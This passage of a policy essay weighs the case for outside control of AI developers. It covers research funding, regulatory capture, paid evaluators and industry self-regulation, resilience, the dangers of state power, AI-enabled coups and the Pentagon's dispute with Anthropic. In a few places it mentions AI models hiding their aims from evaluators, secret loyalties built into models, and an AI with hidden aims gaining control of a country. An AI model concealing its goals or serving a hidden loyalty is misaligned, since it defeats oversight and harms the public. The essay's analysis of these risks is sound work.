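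Medical grants allow a cleaner comparison. Because the NIH may give more to fields that are about to succeed anyway, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues looked at applications just above and just below the cutoff for funding, where success is largely luck (*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, 2019). If ten applications in one field are near the cutoff and seven get money instead of the expected five, the field has had a windfall. They found that an extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, even after allowing for research that public money might have displaced.

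The money produced useful results, but half of those patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, as Polanyi would have expected.

Some of the same economists later studied what would have happened if the NIH budget had been 40 per cent smaller from 1980 to 2007. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, they identified the grants that would not have been funded and checked whether the patents of 557 drugs approved since 2000 cited studies those grants had paid for. For 51 per cent of the drugs, a patent cited at least one such study. A citation does not prove that the drug depended on the study, and the share fell to about 12 per cent when such studies had to make up at least a quarter of a patent's citations.

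The distance between research and product also explains why people disagree about how much credit the state deserves. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* finds that NIH money supported research behind 386 of the 387 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, a figure that admirers of the state can quote. Critics can reply with its finding that 85 per cent of that money went to basic research on the drugs' biological targets rather than to the drugs themselves.

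Public spending on AI safety has been small. Jones thought the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded government body of its kind, began in 2023 with £100 million and in July 2025 announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI in 2023, and a private charity supplied part of the money.

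Academics who want to study large models also need computers they can't afford. In January 2023 an American task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource to give them access to computing power and data. The resource began in 2024 as a much smaller pilot. California's SB 53 ordered a plan for a public computing cluster, to be called CalCompute.

A government could instead make companies pay for the research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares the options in a model where a developer sells access to other firms. Audits and fines raise spending on safety at no cost to the public, but they lower profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them. The firms in this model want safety because accidents cost them money, so it offers little evidence about dangers that would fall mainly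 on other people.

Public budgets also depend on politicians, who change their minds. *John Edward Fogarty* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NIH by about 40 per cent for 2026. Congress gave it $47.2 billion, a small increase, and two months later the administration asked for a cut to $41 billion for 2027. A ten-year programme on AI control would have to keep its funding through several such disputes.

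### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some of the benefit of safety research goes to capability, just as half the patents from NIH grants were for diseases other than the ones the grants targeted. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about safety, published a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to make its language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. The method made the models better behaved and much easier to sell. Someone else might have developed it before long, so how much it sped up the race is uncertain.

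Safety research, such as work to make a model more truthful, can also make the model more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore recommends judging a project by how much it improves safety relative to general capability, and preferably choosing work that adds nothing to capability. A public funder has a further reason to prefer research that only improves safety, because companies will pay for research that also improves capability themselves.

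Funders need a way to tell safety gains from gains in general ability. Suppose that a model scores 60 on a safety test and its larger successor scores 80, although nobody did any safety work in between. The test is then mostly measuring general ability, and a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies do this to improve their image, and proposes that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report how closely its scores follow capability. Funders could easily make this a condition of a grant. It should not be the only condition, since work that makes a model both safer and more capable may still be worthwhile if the gain in safety is large enough.

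*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that governments and charities should also ask whether the research might do harm and which institution is best placed to conduct it. For example, universities may be well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model.

Subsidising companies' computing power is riskier. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which the effect depends on how much performance a company gives up by being careful. If it gives up a lot, helping the leader can make the race safer, because a bigger lead leaves it more room for precautions. If it gives up little, the same help can push the weaker company to take fewer precautions in order to keep up. Helping the more safety-conscious company works best when its rivals care very little about safety, so an official allocating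 the subsidies would need to know how careful each company is.

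## Whether regulators can know enough and stay independent

An official who licenses, inspects or subsidises AI companies has to understand their work without coming to side with them. Coase had warned economists against comparing a flawed market with a perfect government. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the American economist Harold Demsetz called this mistake the "nirvana approach". He was criticising Kenneth Arrow's claim that private firms do too little research because it is risky and rivals can copy the results. Demsetz answered that Arrow had shown only that markets fall short of an ideal, and that to justify a larger role for government, Arrow would have had to show that a real government would do better.

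Demsetz defended markets by arguing that an imperfect institution should be compared with the available alternatives rather than with an ideal. The same rule applies to regulators, so their mistakes alone don't justify rejecting regulation. An agency that missed one dangerous AI model in five might still stop several that the companies would have released.

### Dispersed knowledge and purchased rules

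Friedrich Hayek doubted that any central authority could know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

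Thomas describes a similar problem for an AI regulator. Companies keep the details of training and testing secret, and their staff have never written down some of the important know-how. Government salaries and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret the details. A rule written for one generation of models also needs revising for the next.

But Hayek's argument favours markets only where prices carry the missing knowledge. A tin shortage raises the price that users pay, whereas the price of an AI subscription includes nothing for a small chance of extinction, so the market doesn't gather that knowledge either. Hayek also allowed that a body of experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on certain poisons. His objection is much stronger against officials who try to direct a laboratory's daily work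 than against an agency that sets a few limits and makes companies hand over their test results.

George Stigler thought that a regulator who knew enough might still serve the wrong people. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule costs 300 million consumers $1 each and gives three companies $100 million each. Few consumers would spend an afternoon fighting it, but each company could spend $50 million to get it and still profit. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with the railways. He also noted that the federal board regulating airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938.

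Seven years later, Congress voted to end that board's control of routes and fares over the objections of most large airlines, so the industry doesn't always win. Stigler's theory remains a serious worry for AI safety, though, because each person can still leave the lobbying to others, even with far more than a dollar at stake.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how an industry can get the rules it wants with the help of people who have no stake in its profits. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers like them because the legal shops have to close for a day. A politician can use the Baptists' moral arguments to justify a law that also helps the bootleggers.

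*Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how environmentalists and the producers of high-sulphur eastern coal both backed a rule that made new power stations clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. The rule protected the eastern mines, but it cost far more than limiting how much sulphur a power station could emit. The environmentalists were right that sulphur was harmful, but their alliance with the coal producers left them with a worse rule than they could have had. Few of their supporters would have looked at the details that made it worse.

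### The Atomic Energy Commission and Boeing

The consultants of 1946 wanted an atomic authority with enough technical skill to recognise new dangers. The American Atomic Energy Commission had that skill, but from 1954 it also had the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe.

In 1964 and 1965 the commission's experts updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that it might kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not publish the results until 1973. In 1970 and 1971 its engineers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a small model of a reactor, and steam blew out most of the water before the water reached the core. The commission issued interim rules and continued licensing reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own scientists testified that they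 doubted the rules were adequate, and it tightened them at the end of 1973.

The commission knew about both dangers, so ignorance does not explain its behaviour. Stigler's theory does not fully explain it either, because power companies had been in no hurry to build reactors. Much of the pressure came from the government, which wanted nuclear power to succeed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and its safety work passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 1975.

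Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion helped less than reformers had hoped. Many of the same people stayed on as regulators, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced them. An agency whose only job is safety is also biased toward caution, because the public will blame it for an accident but not for the electricity that a rejected plant would have produced.

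The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the opposite weakness. Congress took away its duty to promote air travel in 1996, but the agency depended on manufacturers for much of its knowledge. It had long let some of their engineers check designs on its behalf. At first the FAA appointed these engineers and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office with roughly 45 staff.

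The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that in a simulator test years earlier, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the company did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Delegation is a sensible answer to Hayek because it lets the people with the knowledge make the decisions, but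 at Boeing those people also had managers who wanted the plane finished.

Better information might not have been enough, though. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

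Flying also became steadily safer during decades of delegation, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation always fails. Congress kept it in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers. The case is still a warning to people who propose aviation as a model for AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports licensed AI auditors partly on the ground that Boeing would not decide alone whether a faulty plane could fly. In practice, the FAA could check Boeing's decision only when Boeing told it about the fault.

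### Sacks's charge of capture

For more than a year, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and his argument has improved. In October 2025 he said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the charge suited rival companies and that Clark and Amodei were sincerely concerned. By March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He said that a permit system would amount to capture whatever the motive, because it would help big companies and keep out new ones (MRC Free Speech America (2026)). This is Yandle's argument, and anyone can test it by reading the proposed rules.

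In November he was more specific. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that Amodei's plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03 per cent of the $65 billion in annual revenue it was on course for in August, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 40 per cent.

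Amodei answers that start-ups would pay nothing. He says that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain size (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would cover the start-up in the example. A challenger earning $600 million would pay 3.3 per cent of its revenue, a small but real handicap. Thomas adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, and that this expense keeps newcomers out rather than the paperwork.

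The exemption weakens Sacks's charge but creates a safety problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. If lawmakers extend the rules to these models, the costs will fall on small companies after all. A law can reduce this conflict by basing its thresholds on what a model can do, but someone then has to pay to test the small models.

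*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval agency. Liability avoids the risk of a captured regulator, but it would not deter anyone from causing an extinction. Sacks also predicted in August that an agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. These two objections concern the regulator's competence, and they would apply even if Anthropic had never asked for an agency.

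### Extinction as a distraction

Critics on the other side think the companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which kept asking for more evidence of harm. In 2023, he argues, European politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act then under negotiation threatened profits. By warning about the end of civilisation, he says, the companies made those problems look small and presented themselves as the only ones able to control their creations. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning and praised American companies' voluntary rules.

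The sequence suggests that the warnings weakened the law, but doesn't show it. The AI Act that Europe adopted in 2024 kept rules against discrimination from the Commission's 2021 draft and added duties for the makers of the most capable models. Many of the people who warn about extinction are academics with no company to protect. Kayser-Bril's argument is more convincing about how legislators spend their time. A company may well prefer a debate about a disaster in 2035 to one about the people its product is harming this year, even if it sincerely fears the disaster.

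Sacks thinks talk of extinction leads to too much regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks it leads to too little. Both could still be right about the companies' self-interest, because industries have used their influence to get strict rules as well as weak ones.

### Telling capture from conviction

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A company's support for a rule that benefits it does not prove capture. Carpenter also distinguishes the familiar kind, which keeps competitors out, from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind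 it.

A company that wanted to exclude rivals, one that wanted weak rules, and one that sincerely wanted to be restrained would probably each ask for different laws.

| | To exclude rivals | To avoid restraint | Out of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | The same costs as large ones | Of little concern | Exempt unless their models are dangerous |
| Power to stop a model | Strong, at least against newcomers | Weak against everyone | Strong, including against the company's own models |
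| Stricter state laws | Keep those that burden rivals | Override them | Keep them |
| An amendment that hurts only the company | Oppose | Oppose | Accept if it improves safety |

Anthropic's support for exemptions counts against the first motive. Its October draft bill seemed to fit the second better, since it would have overridden state laws and made models hard to stop. Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, and read it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Amodei's November principles, which would let government block the company's own models, fit the third motive. Anthropic's lobbying when a bill granting that power comes close to passing will be better evidence of its motives than either document.

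A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements, but some are ambiguous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to the safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made, including strict filters on biological questions, support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices. The filters are good evidence of sincerity because they annoy paying customers and don't hinder rivals. Support for export controls is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

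Investors' reactions may provide another test. If large developers' shares rise whenever a strict bill advances, while challengers lose value, investors expect the bill to protect the large developers. That would support Sacks's claim about the bill's effects, but it would not show whether the executives were sincere.

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, and that degree matters more to the case for outside control than anyone's motives. Capture is weak if industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off with it, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose again that builders left to themselves run a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If lobbying raises the chance under an authority from 2 to 4 per cent, the authority is weakly captured and still worth having, provided it doesn't cost too much. If lobbying raises it to 7 per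 cent, perhaps because everyone trusts a meaningless certificate and stops worrying, the authority should be abolished. Proof that an industry has influenced its regulator therefore isn't enough to justify abolishing the regulator, and may be a reason to design a better one.

### Evaluators the companies pay

A common design would have private firms check the developers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations", which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal officials. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such organisations. This design partly answers Hayek, because specialists close to the technology can update their methods faster than an agency can. But LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations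 that certify them.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator only if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out bribes, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please the developer. An evaluator that earns $5 million a year from a developer will receive this year's fee whatever it finds, but it may lose the next nine years' fees, worth $45 million, if the developer then hires a more lenient evaluator. Because there are only about five frontier developers, it would also lose about a fifth of its possible customers.

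An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, changed this for about half of 473 plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

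Lawmakers could easily copy the central fund and the random assignment for AI, but the repeated measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but nobody has an instrument that reveals whether an AI model is hiding its aims, so a lenient evaluator is harder to catch. LawAI would instead make insurance compulsory, which puts an insurer's own money at risk but helps only with accidents the insurer could afford to cover.

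Friendship, as well as money, can tie evaluators to the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to restrain it, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In the volume that Carpenter and Moss edited, the law professor James Kwak calls this danger cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the views of people they like, admire or resemble, without anyone offering them anything. Yet METR published its severe review of Anthropic's risk report a month after Gyges wrote, so friendship evidently did not stop it from criticizing the company. Gyges's other objection, that METR is too small to restrain Anthropic, is harder to answer because Anthropic can withdraw whatever access and authority it has given METR.

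### Embedded examiners and industry bodies

Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners see problems early and learn how a firm really operates, which gives the regulator knowledge it would otherwise lack. They also have a legal right to be there, which the evaluation group METR does not have at AI companies.

Regulators' record on independence is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed said that capture set in within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to a different power plant after a maximum of seven years. An AI regulator could rotate its examiners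 more often, since there are few companies, and could bar them from working for a company they had examined. Such a ban makes recruitment harder when the companies are the main employers of people with the right skills, and the longer it lasts, the more expertise the agency loses.

Thomas would accept closer ties between regulators and industry in return for more knowledge. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to join an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules, while a new federal agency approves the rules and can overrule the body. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine brokers or ban them from the business for life. Its annual budget of $1.3 billion comes from the industry and is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. Small changes to FINRA's rules can take effect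 at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could pay market salaries, borrow safety researchers from its members and revise a test within weeks. Because every member would have to obey the rules, careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. The law would also protect members from antitrust suits.

The obvious danger of self-regulation is that the members will write rules to suit themselves. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost up to $125 as a result. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them. Thomas mentions the scandal and replies that it led the SEC to require more outsiders on the governing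 board.

He admits that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen powerful members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. An agency could watch so few companies much more closely, but they could also agree among themselves much more easily. In the Nasdaq case, outside economists caught the dealers by looking at published prices. If AI companies quietly adopted a weak test for deception, few people outside them would have the data to notice. The supervising agency would therefore need its own experts who could recognise a bad rule. It would then face Hayek's problem itself, though in a milder form, since criticising a test takes less knowledge than inventing one.

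### Resilience instead of permission

Some researchers would ask much less of the regulator. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a broad range of defences and institutional reform, and they call resilience, which Wildavsky also favoured, the most neglected defence.

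In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier, which one discovery could break by making training cheaper. They would rather strengthen defences against attack. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find flaws in their own computers. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers better, which would help against a plague whether or not its designer had used AI. Their precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people for years, and although anyone can download it, it has become a standard tool of defence.

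This plan meets Hayek's objection well, because no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. If an attack must get past three defences and each stops half of all attempts, only one in eight succeeds, whatever tool the attacker used. That figure holds only if the defences fail independently. If a system is clever enough that any attack that beats one defence also beats the other two, half of its attacks would succeed.

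Resilience also needs capable government, and in many more places than licensing does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the federal government is not known for doing these well. Demsetz's rule calls for comparing their plan with licensing as a real American government would carry out each. An agency that inspects five companies might be easier to run well than a programme to protect every hospital. The two approaches can also be combined, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves favour compulsory transparency and audits.

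The deeper disagreement is about how suddenly the danger could arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI's abilities are likely to jump profoundly within two to ten years, and disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If that jump comes while hospitals are still repairing their computers, the repairs will be too late to protect them.

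Both sides look to AI research for early evidence. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that frontier AI agents had written, and conclude that the agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development work. Both can be true if most of that work consists of tasks whose success a computer can check. If agents also begin to choose good research questions, there will be much less time to build resilience and for a regulator to learn.

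## The danger of giving states the power

Even an expert, independent authority could be dangerous. A state that can stop everyone else from building a powerful technology can keep that technology for itself, and perhaps nobody could then stop the state. Premise 6, that an outside authority would do better than the builders, fails if the authority's way of preventing one catastrophe causes another.

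### Secret programmes without a profit motive

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of germ weapons. Over the next two years Soviet leaders enlarged their secret germ weapons programme and created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines, to hide much of it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and said it had employed more than 30,000 people and prepared smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

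The American government also did harm in secret. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for its atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could protect workers making bombs. With at most one exception, they did not tell the patients what the injections contained. In April 1947, a few months after the Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme from the army, a commission official told staff not to release papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton found that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Many used tiny doses that probably hurt nobody, but often the subjects had not agreed to take part.

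Profit explains almost none of this. Soviet leaders reportedly suspected that President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of germ weapons was a trick, so they acted from the same fear of a rival that makes companies hurry. The American doctors had a good aim but thought it justified too much. Companies have also hidden harm, as the cigarette makers did for decades, but a court could eventually punish them. A state can make it a crime to reveal its secrets, and victims cannot sue if they don't know what a doctor injected into them.

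These cases do not show that public programmes are usually worse than private ones. Nixon's decision is a counterexample, since he gave up a whole class of weapons without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet case also supports outside control in one respect, because the 1972 treaty has no inspectors, which made the Soviet signature about as reliable as a company's voluntary pledge. States that control AI builders would need outside checks themselves.

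### World government as the lesser evil

Albert Einstein feared the tyranny of a world government, but he wanted one because he feared another war more. In the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and give it the secret of the atomic bomb. He would have let it intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. To reduce Soviet distrust, he wanted the Soviet government to write the first draft of the constitution.

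The philosopher Bertrand Russell was willing to use threats to bring atomic weapons under international control. In 1946 he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that only an international authority with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent atomic war. He thought the United States should press the Soviet Union to join while only the Americans had the bomb, even at the risk of war, and he expected the Soviet government to give in. By 1955 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he and Einstein issued a joint manifesto against nuclear war that appealed to both to settle their disputes peacefully.

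Russell's early plan exposes a difficulty in Einstein's. If a major country refuses to join, the others must either leave the authority incomplete or force the country in, which could start the war the authority was supposed to prevent. Both men also weighed the risk of tyranny against a war they thought almost certain without world government. Eighty years have passed with neither a world government nor such a war, so either their forecast was too pessimistic or the world has been lucky.

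### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends this argument to technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The atomic bomb was grey because it needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, and only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, 8,000 people would now have both the desire and the means to do so.

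Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
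2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

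Changing everyone's motives is hardly possible, so a general solution needs much stronger policing, much stronger global governance, or both. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

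Even very accurate surveillance would flag many innocent people. Suppose the software spots all 8,000 would-be destroyers but also flags one innocent person in 1,000. Officials would then have 8 million innocent suspects, or 1,000 for every real one. Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

He warns that building such a system and keeping it in reserve would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if followers of a bad ideology took it over, no other country would be left to show a better way. But he adds that starting a system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it avoided the need to build one hastily in a crisis. He does not say whether the protection is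 worth the danger.

Controlling AI does not yet require mass surveillance, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. If a home computer could train one, AI would resemble Bostrom's easy bomb, and a government could enforce a ban only by watching nearly everyone. That possibility is a reason to set limits early, while narrow ones can still work, but also to worry about what a government would do to enforce them later.

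### Tyranny that does not end

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks people who want world government to protect against catastrophe overlook the catastrophe it could cause. In *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), he writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. They could have stayed in power with far less brutality, but they were trying to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

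Caplan wrote while preparing the chapter that the best thing about these regimes is that the main ones did not last long (Econlib, 2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses Caplan's reasons why a future regime might not weaken in this way, which include better surveillance, leaders who live much longer, and the absence of rival countries. Without rivals, nobody could compare life under the regime with life elsewhere or, as the Cato Institute points out, move away.

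Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years (Econlib, 2008). In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remains. He concluded that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

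These figures are guesses, as Caplan says. They make his view of world government precise, but they are not evidence for it, because no world government has ever existed. Rival countries are not a sure protection. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through two successions, even though neighbouring South Korea is much richer and freer.

### Wide access and coups without soldiers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, has more immediate reasons to fear concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail to make people safer and would concentrate power. The licensed companies and the government would have full use of the best models, while everyone else had a limited version or none. Howard would make the most powerful models available to everyone,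 so that society as a whole could study their dangers and build defences. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have come from people who use their control of it to gather power and wealth. They thought the rules that AI executives were requesting would entrench those executives.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, shares Howard's fear but rejects his plan. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that good people's AI systems might not defeat bad people's, even if there were many more of them. An attacker could develop a plague in secret and release it before the defenders had a cure. He also doubts that publishing models spreads power very far, since few organisations can afford to train the best ones. He would rather make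 those organisations share control with independent scientists, civil society and others, and let trusted researchers examine their models without taking copies. Howard's plan is reasonable for models whose misuse others can fend off, but poor for a model that lets one user do irreversible harm.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, explains what concentrated control of AI might allow. People who seize power have always needed help from others, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI systems that could fight and govern would make such refusals matter much less.

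Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. The plotter could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company, so the analysis is an argument against leaving the technology with its builders as well as against giving it to the state. Merging all the American laboratories into one government project would give whoever ran it sole access to such systems.

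Nobody has yet tried such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. The case also connects tyranny with loss of control, because a ruler who replaced his army with AI would have to trust it completely. If the AI had hidden aims, he would have given it control of the country.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether a builder may limit what a state does with AI. Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). Its contracts barred the use of Claude for killing by autonomous weapons or for mass spying on Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days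 to accept that term, and Anthropic refused.

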